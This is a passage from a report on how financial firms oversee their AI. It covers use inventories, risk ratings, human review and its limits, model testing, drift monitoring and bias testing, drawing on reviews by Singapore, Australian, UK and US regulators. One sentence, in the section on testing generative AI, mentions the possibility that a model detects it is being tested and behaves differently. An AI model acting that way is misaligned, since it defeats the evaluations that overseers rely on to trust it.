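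In a hypothetical example, a firm's register lists 180 uses of AI. A separate team searches purchasing and network records and finds 120 uses, of which 80 are on the register.

| | Found by the team | Not found by the team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Not on the register | 40 | 50 (estimated) | 90 (estimated) |
| Total | 120 | 150 (estimated) | 270 (estimated) |

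Of the 120 uses the team found, 80 (67%) were on the register. If the team was as likely to find an unregistered use as a registered one, the register holds about 67% of all the firm's uses. The register lists 180 uses, so the estimated total is 180 × 120 / 80 = 270. The two lists together contain 220 different uses, so about 50 are on neither. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 245 to 295.

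A use that is missing from the register is often harder to find elsewhere too. If an employee uses a free chatbot on a personal phone, for example, there is no register entry, invoice or trace on the firm's network. The team in the example found 44% of the registered uses, and the estimate assumes that it also found 44% of the unregistered ones. If unregistered uses were half as easy to find, the team would have found only 22% of them. The 40 it found would then imply 180 unregistered uses and a total of 360, of which the register would hold only half. The true total is therefore higher than the estimate when both lists tend to miss the same uses.

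Some errors instead raise the estimate. A model that the firm built itself won't appear in purchasing records. Suppose 60 of the 180 registered uses were in-house models that the team could not have found. For purchased AI alone, the register would have 120 uses and the estimated total would be 120 × 120 / 80 = 180. Adding the 60 known in-house models gives 240 instead of 270. The search would also have missed any in-house models absent from the register, so the firm would need to look for those separately, for instance by searching its code repositories.

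The team must also match the lists carefully. If 10 of the 40 seemingly unregistered uses were on the register under other names, the overlap would be 90 and the estimated total would fall to 240. Mismatches are likely when the register lists use cases and the network records show only tools.

FINMA assessed whether inventories were complete, but its guidance gives no rates and does not explain how FINMA checked. A supervisor could estimate an inventory's completeness without compiling a full second list, by picking 60 uses at random from the firm's invoices and network logs and looking them up in the inventory. This would give much stronger evidence than a manager's signature. If 40 of the 60 were there, the inventory would probably contain between 54% and 77% of the uses that such records can reveal.

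### Whether trivial uses belong on the list

ASIFMA warned that recording every attribute of every use, including features in suppliers' products, could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of facts for the rest. MAS's deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, called its draft guidelines "proportionate" and "risk-based" when MAS published them in November 2025 (Techgoondu, 2025).

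The time needed to compile an inventory is a strong argument against writing a full entry for every AI use, but a weak one against writing short entries. Suppose a firm has 270 uses, of which 30 are high-risk, and that a full entry takes eight hours and a short one takes 15 minutes. Full entries for every use would take 2,160 hours. Full entries for the 30 high-risk uses and short ones for the other 240 would take 300 hours, and leaving out the 240 would save only 60 of those. The firm would still have to search for all its uses, because it has to find a use before it can decide that the use is trivial.

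A trivial use of AI can also become risky. Licensees in ASIC's review used generative AI to summarise customers' calls and letters, including to help identify people in financial hardship. A firm might first adopt such a tool to save staff from typing notes, and rate it as low-risk. If staff later stopped listening to the calls and relied on the summaries to decide who needed help, the same software would carry much more risk. A short inventory entry listing an owner and an approved purpose would make someone more likely to notice the change.

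Excluding whole types of task has the same weakness. ASIFMA questioned why MAS's draft excluded some uses, such as summarising research papers, and suggested that a tool able to generate content for clients should count as part of the business process. A summariser that helps an analyst with background reading could later be used to write part of a client's investment report.

Firms will probably need their inventories before most of the controls that rely on them. MAS is phasing in the guidelines, as ASIFMA had asked it to consider. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, a year before those for life-cycle controls. MAS's 2024 paper treated inventories as part of risk management systems.

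The objection does hold for everyday individual use. If 4,000 employees use an approved assistant to reword emails, a separate entry for each would make the important entries hard to find and would soon be out of date. One entry for the assistant would be enough, provided it states which data staff may enter and what they may use the assistant for. A team that builds the assistant into its handling of loan applications would need to add a separate entry for that use.

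## Rating the risk of each use and deciding where a person must decide

Once a firm has listed a use of AI, it rates the risk. The rating often determines whether an employee must approve what the AI produces.

### Impact, complexity and reliance

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that most of the Singapore banks MAS reviewed rated AI risk by impact, complexity and reliance. Impact covers financial, operational, regulatory and reputational harm to the bank, its customers or others. Complexity comes from the model itself, or from using AI for something new. Reliance depends on how much the AI may do on its own and how far people check it.

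Staff need a more exact definition of each of these to apply it consistently. A few of the Singapore banks wrote separate definitions of impact for different parts of the business. In the UK, more than half of the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used some test of complexity, and tests designed for AI tended to include factors such as the number of parameters in a model and how easily people can interpret it.

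MAS's paper gives no formula for combining the three dimensions. Suppose a lender scores each from 1 to 3, adds the scores, and treats totals of 3 to 5 as low risk, 6 or 7 as medium, and 8 or 9 as high. The lender has a loan-default model that automatically refuses applicants who score below a minimum and leaves the rest to a loan officer. It also has a tool, built on a large language model, that drafts replies to borrowers' questions for an employee to edit and send.

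| | Loan-default model | Drafting tool, employee sends | Drafting tool, sends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3: people may be unable to borrow | 1: an employee can correct errors first | 2: a wrong date could cause a missed payment |
| Complexity | 2: many decision trees, but staff can see which inputs matter most | 3: staff can't trace why it wrote a sentence | 3: same model |
| Reliance | 3: refuses some people with no human involved | 1: an employee reads every reply | 3: nobody reads the reply first |
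| Total | 8 (high) | 5 (low) | 8 (high) |

The drafting tool moves from low to high risk when the lender gives it permission to send messages, even though the model stays the same. Granting that permission might take one click in a settings menu. If the lender reviews its ratings once a year, the tool could write to customers for months under a rating that assumes an employee reads every reply.

Most of the banks in MAS's review had processes for checking that ratings were still appropriate. They also reviewed the measures behind the ratings, for instance when the business using the AI had changed. This kind of change may soon be common in the UK. DIGIT reports that 16% of the firms that completed the 2026 survey (about 17) used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34% (about 36) either used them or planned to.

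The lender's formula can also rate a high-impact use too low. Suppose the lender replaced the default model with a simple logistic regression and had an officer decide every application. The scores would be 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 1 for reliance, so a model that influences who gets a loan would have the same low rating as a tool that drafts emails. Using the highest of the three scores would avoid this, but it would put every use of a large language model in the top category, however trivial. A better fix might be to keep the total and add a rule that any use scoring 3 on impact is at least medium risk.

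Reliance is probably the easiest dimension to understate. The Singapore banks counted human involvement as reducing risk, so a firm can lower a rating by stating that an employee checks the output. If that employee approves each draft after a two-second glance, the firm relies on the tool almost as much as if the tool sent the messages itself. The firm could rate each use with and without the human check, and accept the lower rating only once it has evidence that the check works.

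Because controls depend on the risk rating, a wrong rating affects all of them. The Singapore banks applied baseline standards to all their AI and added stricter ones where the risk was higher. MAS's draft guidelines kept the three dimensions and made controls, including human oversight, proportionate to the rating, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final version also lets firms tailor their approach to their own risk profile, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. This is sensible, but the reasoning can become circular. A firm might rate a use as low-risk because a person checks it, and then decide that it needs little checking because it is low-risk.

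### Risk to the firm and harm to customers

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of their AI use cases as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. They rated foundation models lower still, with 71% low and 12% high, although these models are among the hardest to explain. Many of those ratings may be right, since firms used foundation models most in operations and IT. But the survey defined materiality by impact and did not account separately for complexity. The definition covered the firm's own solvency and financial performance and the number of customers a model applies to, but not how badly an error could hurt them. If a model overcharges 300 customers by £200 each, the £60,000 total is trivial to a large bank, but losing £200 may be serious for some of the customers.

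ASIC found that some Australian licensees put similar weight on risks to the business. Some used identity-verification models developed overseas. They recognised that a model might miss a fraudster, and they had staff review customers who failed the check. They did not mention that the model might wrongly fail people from some groups more often if its training data did not represent Australian customers.

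An overall error rate can hide such a problem. Suppose 10,000 genuine customers apply, of whom 500 belong to a group that was rare in the training data. The model wrongly fails 1% of the other 9,500 (95 people) and 8% of the 500 (40 people). The overall failure rate is only 1.35%, but people in the smaller group are eight times as likely to have to prove who they are. Manual review would let most of them through, after a delay that other customers did not face.

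ASIC accepted that many uses only improved efficiency or advised staff who made the decisions, which probably explains why some licensees identified few harms to consumers. In other cases the reasoning was weak. Some licensees noted that a model could be wrong but relied on customers to contest the result or staff to override it, without considering customers who give up. A person who abandons an application leaves no complaint and no override, so the model would appear from the firm's records to have worked.

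Licensees also missed some legal risks. In Australia, a firm must define which customers a financial product suits and direct its distribution towards them. A model that chooses who receives marketing could pick people outside that target market, but licensees generally did not identify this risk. When ASIC raised it, they pointed to existing compliance controls or to a human in the loop. But an employee who approves the wording of an advertisement without seeing the list of recipients can't tell whether it is going to the wrong people.

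Very few licensees raised the risk of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that produce unfair outcomes, until ASIC asked about it. Bias was less relevant to some of their uses, but a firm's own risk assessment may not include a question about it. Some licensees knew that their data might be biased but did not appear to keep testing whether outcomes differed between groups. A single test at launch would miss a disparity that appeared later, for instance after a lender started advertising to a new group of borrowers.

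One licensee noticed that a model was underestimating the risk of a particular group, so it adjusted the model's settings, which raised the prices offered to that group. It later introduced other assessments that it acknowledged might qualify some people in the group for a lower price, but it kept using the adjusted model's outputs for them. ASIC saw no evidence that the licensee had considered how this affected customers, given its legal duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly".

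The adjustment could have been correct on average and still unfair to most of the group. For example, a model might give 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default when 60 of them will default. The lender corrects the estimate to 6% and charges everyone more. But if 800 have a 4% risk and the other 200 have a 14% risk, the lender is overcharging the 800 and still undercharging the 200. Its total losses would match its forecast, so checking the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. With the extra assessments, the lender might have been able to tell the two kinds of borrower apart. ASIC did not publish how many customers the real licensee's decision affected or how much more they paid.

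### Fairness, disclosure and contesting a decision

Of the 23 licensees in ASIC's review, 12 had AI policies, guidance or checklists that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination. Ten had written requirements or principles on telling consumers about AI. Some mentioned contestability in principle, but none appeared to have specific arrangements for it.

Even these figures may overstate firms' oversight. Some of the fairness policies contained only broad principles, and ASIC could not tell how staff put them into practice. Some of the disclosure policies only prompted staff to consider whether disclosure was appropriate.

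Most of the banks in MAS's review had general statements on fair and transparent use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes some that also linked each principle to particular controls, and each control to the team responsible for it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of UK firms, 34% of respondents had AI-specific practices on data ethics, bias and fairness, 40% relied on more general practices, and about a quarter reported neither.

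Deciding when to disclose AI use is harder than the count of policies suggests. Licensees asked ASIC how much AI had to be involved before they should tell customers, whether customers would find the disclosure useful, and whether they needed to start disclosing models that had been in use for years. ASIC agreed that disclosure gives consumers only limited protection. If every letter carried a notice that AI had helped write it, most people would soon stop reading the notice.

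One insurer used another company's AI to index documents that claimants submitted, some of which contained sensitive personal information. It recognised that claimants might worry about this but decided not to tell them specifically. Its privacy policy already said that it shared data with third parties, and the data stayed in Australia. Claimants did not learn that AI would read their documents or whether they could opt out. The AI only organised the files, so claimants had no AI decision to contest, but ASIC thought the insurer could still lose their trust.

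Disclosure matters more when the AI affects the outcome, because people are unlikely to contest something they don't know about. Some licensees told ASIC that customers could use the firm's ordinary complaints process. That could work if the process lets customers find out the reasons for a decision and get errors corrected. Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan because a model read their monthly income as $3,400 instead of $4,300. The applicant needs to know that income counted against them and what figure the lender used. The person handling the complaint needs the authority to correct the figure and have the application reassessed. A lender that can't explain its credit model could not reliably tell the applicant that income counted against them.

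### What "human in the loop" covers

Most licensees told ASIC that most of their models had a human in the loop, but they used the phrase loosely. It could mean that a person made each decision, reviewed only exceptions, tested the model periodically or helped to train it.

"Human in the loop" can describe arrangements that offer a customer very different protection. A loan officer who decides every application can stop a mistake about one applicant. Someone who reviews exceptions can do so only if that applicant's case is among them. A person who tests the model every quarter may discover that it has been treating a whole group badly, but by then the lender has turned those people away. A firm could reasonably use all three methods, but a board or a supervisor can't tell from the phrase which of them it uses.

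Some licensees had deliberately made a person responsible for every decision that involved AI, and had documented that policy. This makes it clear who must answer for a mistake, but it does not give that person enough time or information to catch one. ASIC also advises licensees to consider whether they have staff with the skills to review their AI's output.

When AI made decisions without a person, it generally worked within limits that people had set. For example, a credit score might have to reach a minimum, or a transaction might go to staff if a model scored its risk of fraud above a set level. Because the AI applies the limit to each customer, a firm that sets it wrongly will repeat the mistake until someone looks at the results.

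UK firms reported in 2024 that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, according to the Bank of England. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the AI could make a range of decisions but was designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

That 2% is a share of use cases, and the share of decisions could be much larger. If 98 of 100 use cases made 100 decisions a day each and the other two made 50,000 each, perhaps by screening card payments, those two would make 91% of the decisions. The number and share of autonomous use cases therefore don't show how many customers are affected by decisions that nobody has looked at.

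DIGIT's figures from the 2026 survey count firms instead. Of the firms that completed the full survey, about 46% had agents that carried out actions within set rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Because the two surveys count different things, their matching 2% figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

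The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance forecasts a more gradual change, in which people will move from doing tasks themselves towards setting limits, granting permissions and overseeing results, according to a summary by the law firm TLT, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. A firm could claim to have a human in the loop at almost any stage of that change, so its inventory would be more useful if it recorded what the person sees, whether they see it before or after the AI acts, and whether they can change the result.

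A firm has the strongest reason to require a human decision when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when the person can find information that the model lacks. A loan officer, for example, might learn that an applicant's income fell last year because of parental leave and has since recovered. An officer who sees only the score and the application form the model used can add much less, and a good appeals process might protect customers better than that officer's review.

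### How often reviewers catch errors

ASIC's report gives no figures for how often reviewers noticed a wrong output. Researchers have studied this in experiments, mostly outside finance, and the results are not encouraging.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower would default, with the help of an algorithm's risk estimate. The participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy well and did not adjust their reliance on it to its performance. They were not loan officers, whose training and experience might help them do better.

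Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, supposedly from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

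Generative AI can mislead skilled people in the same way. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the AI was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't.

Errors may also become harder to notice as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading a letter is a different task from searching a picture, but an employee who has approved 300 good drafts in a row could well read the next one less carefully. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors,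 which will offset some of the benefit of its accuracy.

None of these experiments shows how often a bank's own staff would catch errors. An employee checking a repayment date in a draft can look it up in the customer's account, which is easier than interpreting a scan. Someone reviewing a default prediction has no record to check it against, because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted. A firm can measure its own rate by adding known errors to reviewers' normal work and counting how many they find.

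Some people in the industry already doubt that manual checks are enough. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that a global survey found "traditional manual oversight" a poor fit for AI in finance. It also cites a warning in the survey results that errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions. The survey reflects judgements about oversight in general and did not measure reviewers' performance.

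### How much one reviewer can do

Even a good reviewer can check only a limited number of outputs. Suppose a lender's AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, 2% of them wrong, and one employee reads 200 chosen at random, with just over two minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The employee catches 70% of the errors in what they read, well above the rate for the experienced radiologists. The lender then triples its use of the AI and keeps the same reviewer.

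| | 1,000 outputs a day | 3,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs among the 200 read | 4 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Errors that pass | 17.2 | 57.2 |
| Share of errors caught | 14% | 4.7% |

The reviewer works just as hard and as well after the increase, but more than three times as many errors get through. Training won't solve this, because a perfect reviewer would still catch only the four errors in the 200 outputs they read. Hiring two more reviewers would bring the share of errors caught back to 14%, but about 52 errors a day would still get through.

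The lender could not get back to 17.2 undetected errors a day by hiring alone. Fifteen people reading all 3,000 outputs would catch 42 of the 60 errors and miss 18. With only the original reviewer, the lender would have to reduce the AI's error rate from 2% to about 0.6% to get back to 17.2.

A sensible firm would not choose the 200 outputs at random. It would have the reviewer read the ones most likely to be wrong, much as the firms in ASIC's review sent suspicious transactions to staff. Suppose the lender flags 200 of its 1,000 daily outputs, and those 200 contain 15 of the 20 errors. The same reviewer would catch 10.5 errors a day instead of 2.8 with no extra reading time, which makes targeted review a much better way to stop errors than random review.

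It does require a flag that picks out errors well, and a model's own confidence may be a poor one, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A second AI system could do the flagging. ASIC saw early uses of AI to find signs of financial hardship that staff had missed in conversations with customers. But a second model trained on similar data might miss the same errors as the first.

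To learn how many errors the flag misses, the lender must also read some unflagged outputs. If the reviewer spent 50 of the 200 daily readings on a random sample of these, they would catch about 8 errors a day instead of 10.5. Over 20 working days they would read 1,000 unflagged outputs and find about four errors. This is slow, but without it the lender could not tell whether the flag was missing five errors a day or 50.

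Targeting does not remove the problem of volume either. At 3,000 outputs a day, the same flag would pick out 600, containing 45 of the 60 errors. One reviewer could read a third of the flagged outputs and would catch 10.5 errors, leaving 49.5 of the 60 undetected. The lender would need three reviewers to read everything flagged.

The firm must also choose its exceptions with customers in mind. A lender worried about losses will want a person to review borderline applicants before it lends to them. Wrongly refusing an applicant loses it only a little business, so it may never flag clear refusals for review. Its reviewers could then do their job well without ever seeing the applicants the model had unfairly refused.

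## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A person who checks loan decisions one at a time may never notice that a model rejects too many applicants overall. A firm has to examine many results together to find that kind of fault, both in testing before launch and in monitoring afterwards.

### Testing a predictive model

If a lender uses 50,000 past loans to train a model that predicts defaults, then tests it on the same loans, the model may do well because it has memorised quirks in those records, a fault known as overfitting. Developers therefore usually train the model on perhaps 40,000 of the loans and test it on the other 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that banks in Singapore also tested models on data from a different period. This is a harder test, because loans held back at random reflect the same economic conditions as the training loans.

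Developers must also choose what to measure. If a bank processes 100,000 card payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing classifies 99.8% of them correctly. A model that catches 180 of the frauds but also flags 3,000 genuine payments classifies only about 97% correctly, yet it is far more useful to the fraud team. The Singapore banks tried to match the measure to the model's purpose, which could mean accepting more false alarms to catch more fraud.

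At most of the banks, developers and validators had to agree on thresholds for acceptable performance and write them down. A firm should do both before the test, since a developer who has seen the results can pick a threshold that the model already meets. MAS also describes tests that change one input to see how the output changes, compare results across customer groups, and use extreme inputs to find where a model fails.

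One bank required independent validation of all its AI. Most of the others used it only for higher-risk AI and relied on peer review for the rest, usually by another development team in the same reporting line. A peer may spot a coding error as well as an independent validator can, but may be more reluctant to delay a launch that the two teams' shared manager wants.

### Two kinds of drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, such as more applicants with heavy debts. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as when the same debts lead to more defaults after interest rates rise. The table illustrates both for a model that sorts applicants into three bands with predicted default rates of 2%, 5% and 12%.

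| | At launch | After data drift | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band | 50% of applicants, 2% default | 30% of applicants, 2% default | 50% of applicants, 3% default |
| Medium-risk band | 30% of applicants, 5% default | 35% of applicants, 5% default | 30% of applicants, 8% default |
| High-risk band | 20% of applicants, 12% default | 35% of applicants, 12% default | 20% of applicants, 18% default |
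| Predicted defaults overall | 4.9% | 6.55% | 4.9% |
| Actual defaults overall | 4.9% | 6.55% | 7.5% |
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The population stability index, which MAS describes as a common measure of data drift, compares the current mix of applicants with the mix at launch. For each band of applicants, the lender multiplies the change in the band's share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results across bands. Under a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

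In this example, the index would flag a model that still predicts accurately and miss the one that now predicts far too few defaults. The lender would detect this concept drift only by comparing predictions with actual defaults, and if the model predicts defaults within a year, it must wait a year for the full results. Until then, it can watch for early signs, such as borrowers who miss their first payment.

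The banks in MAS's review generally monitored the same measures they had tested before launch. Some set one threshold for an early warning and others for retraining or rebuilding the model. After a major rebuild, the bank had to validate and approve the model again. Some banks let certain models, such as fraud detectors, retrain automatically because fraudsters often change their methods. They limited what could change without approval, for instance by allowing newer data but not a new design, and monitored these models more strictly.

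### Why generative AI needs other tests

Testers have to decide what a good summary of a customer's call must contain, because no later event will show whether the summary was right. Experts might take 200 recorded calls from borrowers in difficulty, list the facts that a summary of each call should include, such as a job loss or an illness, and count how many the AI leaves out. Comparing the AI's wording with an expert's summary isn't enough, because two good summaries may share very few words.

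The more advanced banks in MAS's review built test sets like this from their own records or their experts' work. A model that summarises news articles well may do badly on complaints about a particular bank's products. These banks looked up published results for the model, tested it on their own tasks, and then tested the complete system, which could contain several models. Some faults appear only in the complete system. For example, the language model might accurately summarise a policy that is out of date because the search tool retrieved last year's version.

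A firm also needs to repeat its tests when it changes the prompt, the instructions it gives the model. A new instruction to keep summaries under 50 words could lead the same model to omit the job loss. The output can also vary between runs of the same prompt. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, there is a 90% chance that a single run will miss it and a 35% chance that ten runs will.

Even if the AI makes no serious omission in its summaries of 200 randomly chosen calls, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 bad summaries in every 10,000 calls. This estimate assumes that the model does not detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

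After launch, the Singapore banks relied partly on feedback from people. Most also had filters that checked the AI's inputs and outputs for problems such as personal data or toxic language. Filters can detect an account number much more easily than an omission, such as a summary that leaves out a job loss.

### A credit model without monitoring

The lender in ASIC's main case, which used a "black box" model to predict defaults, had very little of this in place. It had no overall AI strategy and no policies on how staff should design, launch or oversee AI. Its risk framework did not mention the main AI risks, such as complex models that nobody can explain.

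The lender's internal report, dated about ten months after launch, also criticised the model's "poor governance and a lack of a monitoring process". If the report called the model stable only because the spread of scores had not changed, that was weak evidence, since concept drift can occur without changing the scores. After only ten months, the lender also could not have compared any of the model's live predictions with a full year of repayments.

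The report proposed making the model explainable, documented and properly governed, but the lender took several more months to replace it with a simpler one. ASIC does not explain the delay, but the lender may have had no backup. The Singapore banks generally had contingency plans for AI in critical functions, such as another system or a manual process, and a few could switch off their most critical AI immediately. If the Australian lender scored 1,000 applicants a month and took four months to replace the model, it would have scored another 4,000 people with a model its own staff had criticised.

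The lender could also have used the simpler replacement model to rescore past applicants and identify people whom the old model might have treated wrongly. ASIC does not mention any rescoring, so the case is strong evidence of poor control but does not establish that the old model's scores were wrong.

Meanwhile the lender was updating its governance and risk frameworks and planning to use more AI, saying it would otherwise be "left behind" by competitors. Skipping the groundwork probably saved it little time, because it had to replace this model so soon, though competition is a fair reason to adopt AI. The lender deserves credit for writing a frank internal report, which went to a senior committee.

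### Two lenders whose scores shifted

ASIC also contrasted two cases involving default models. In one, an outside supplier adjusted how the results of Licensee A's model translated into scores. Licensee A noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. In the other, Licensee B noticed unexpected scores during its routine weekly monitoring. It traced the cause, then checked whether any customers had been affected and found none.

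Licensee A's customers may have escaped harm too, but without testing or records the firm couldn't easily tell. Suppliers don't always announce changes, so a lender may first learn of one through its own weekly check.

Finding the cause of a problem with a model matters because problems that look the same can need different responses. ASIC criticised an unnamed licensee for adjusting a model's thresholds until the outputs fitted the firm's risk appetite, without looking for the cause or assessing the effect on customers.

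A lender that approves applicants who score at least 600 might see its approval rate fall suddenly from 70% to 62%. It could restore the 70% rate by lowering the cut-off to 580.

| Cause of the fall | Effect of lowering the cut-off to 580 | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier lowered every score by 20 points | The same people get loans as before | Test the change, then record the new cut-off and the reason for it |
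| Applicants have heavier debts | The lender makes riskier loans | Decide whether to accept more defaults |
| A data fault deletes some applicants' incomes, costing each of them 100 points | Riskier applicants take the place of people whose incomes are missing | Repair the fault and reassess the people affected |

A manager who monitored only the approval rate would think the lender had solved the problem in all three cases.

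A small number of licensees that were new to AI tested their models only before and during launch, then waited for something to trigger a review. This saves work, but a wrongly refused applicant who goes to another lender won't trigger one. ASIC preferred periodic reviews of both the data and the outputs.

### Models already in use

When licensees tightened their policies, they did not always apply them to existing models, or expect staff to. For example, one licensee told ASIC that it considered disclosure only for new models, but it had an older model that directly affected people making insurance claims. Several years earlier, it had considered whether to tell claimants about that model, but without a formal process.

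A stricter testing policy that applies only to new models would at first exclude most of a firm's AI. Of the 433 live use cases that ASIC could date, licensees had launched 297 before 2023. If every licensee had introduced such a policy at the start of 2023, 69% of the 433 would still have been outside it in December.

Testing an old model against a new standard can be difficult because the original training data may be gone and the developers may have left. The Singapore banks revalidated models already in use, and revalidated critical ones more often and more thoroughly. When revalidating an old model, a firm can bring it up to the firm's current standard or decide to retire it.

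### Checks at a single point in time

When APRA examined some of Australia's largest financial institutions in late 2025, it found weak controls over how they monitored AI after launch, changed it and retired it. Institutions relied on checks made at one point in time or on samples, and few validated or monitored their AI continuously. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills to examine AI.

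If a firm reviews a model once a year, a fault that starts at a random time will last six months on average before the next review. With weekly checks, the average falls to three or four days, provided the checks can detect the fault. A review can also miss a fault if it covers only a sample of decisions. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a reviewer who reads 50 chosen at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no sign of it.

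APRA argued that such methods are "ill suited" to models that learn, adapt and degrade over time. The criticism also applies to the many models in finance that stay fixed after launch until the firm retrains them, because they can become less accurate as customers or the economy change.

APRA also found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining the controls on changes and releases. If a team goes from releasing 10 changes a month to 60 with the same two reviewers, they can spend only a sixth as much time on each.

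The letter gives no details of what went wrong when institutions retired AI. One danger is that staff keep using a model's results after it is retired, for example if a collections team still decides whom to call from a spreadsheet of old scores. The firm also needs to keep enough records to answer later complaints about decisions made using the model.

MAS reported that all the banks it reviewed paid significant attention to monitoring, but its paper was a collection of good practices.

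### Bias testing by US health insurers

Sixteen US states surveyed large health insurers about AI, and 93 companies took part. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that of the 84 companies that answered the questions on testing, 25 (30%) did not test their modelling data for bias and 21 (25%) did not test outcomes for bias. These figures are self-reported, but the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether companies were complying with the law, which should have made companies more candid.

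More companies had written principles than tested outcomes for bias. Of the 84 companies, 77 had principles modelled on those of the state regulators' national association, so at least 14 had such principles but did not do this testing.

Humphreys (2025) reported to a committee of state regulators, in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, that only 32 companies used statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race. An insurer can't compare outcomes by race unless it knows or can estimate its customers' race. So at least 31 of the 63 companies that tested outcomes either got this information another way, such as from customers themselves, or tested only for differences by other characteristics, such as age and sex.

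The survey's figures on drift are less reliable. Humphreys lists 63 companies that tested for it and 25 that did not, which adds up to 88 companies instead of 84. On a separate question, 60 of the 84 said they documented drift. The states' earlier surveys of car, home and life insurers did not focus on testing in this way, so they are not a good comparison.

DeFrain and colleagues reproduce the companies' own descriptions, which varied widely. Some companies named the measures they used and the groups they compared, while one said only that it used an "industry standard approach". Another checked daily how often employees corrected the AI's output, and retrained the model if its accuracy fell below a threshold. This check works only while employees are catching the errors, because if they stopped reading the output, they would make no corrections and the model would appear perfect.

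### What an examiner would find

Twelve US states have piloted a common set of exhibits for examining insurers' AI. According to the law firm Foley's guide, *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, one exhibit covers the details of high-risk systems and another the data behind the models. Connecticut has gone further and proposed ongoing testing of insurers' AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). To use either kind of evidence, an examiner would need to know how to recognize poor monitoring in an insurer's records.

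A missing baseline is one of the easiest faults to spot, because when an examiner asks how the model performed at launch, the firm can supply only this month's chart. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a current error rate of 6% is an improvement or twice the original rate. Licensee A would have had this problem after its supplier's recalibration, because it had no record of what the change had done.

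If a firm has moved a threshold without finding out why approvals fell, its settings history might show the cut-off falling from 600 to 580 with the note "restore approvals". The examiner should look for an analysis of the cause dated before the change. An analysis that the firm wrote after the regulator asked for it may be correct, but it can't have informed the decision.

If no one is responsible for handling alerts, the log might show 40 alerts in six months, 31 of them still open, all sent to the shared mailbox of a project team that no longer exists. Most of the Singapore banks had a process for reporting, tracking and resolving problems, and they generally escalated the more serious ones.

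If a monitoring log contains no alerts, the model may be working well, or the thresholds may be too loose to catch problems. An examiner could check by asking the firm to run data from a past recession through its monitoring system. If the system still raises no alerts, the thresholds are probably too loose.

### How much monitoring a low-risk use needs

Firms can reasonably object that continuous monitoring is excessive for a tool that sorts documents or rewords emails. Even when the checks are automatic, people have to deal with the alerts. If a firm has 270 uses of AI, 30 of them high-risk, and checks four measures for each use every week, a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce about 560 false alarms a year. Staff would have to investigate them all, and may start to ignore the real alarms. The firm could reduce the number to about 100 by checking the 240 lower-risk uses quarterly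 instead.

Regulators have generally accepted this argument. APRA expects monitoring to be continuous but proportionate to how critical the use is, and MAS's draft guidelines tied controls to the risk rating, as Rahmat Lim noted. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told US state regulators in August 2026 that governance should be proportional to the risk of each use, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

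Continuous monitoring can consist of periodic checks. Licensee B caught its problem with a weekly check, and a lender that receives repayment data monthly gains nothing by recalculating its default model's accuracy every hour.

For a low-risk document sorter, a firm may only need to name an owner, record the error rate at launch, give staff an easy way to report mistakes and check 50 documents each quarter. That sample could easily miss a small fault, but the fault would only misfile a few documents. The firm would need to check more often if it later used the sorter to decide which insurance claims were urgent.

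## Overseeing AI bought from suppliers

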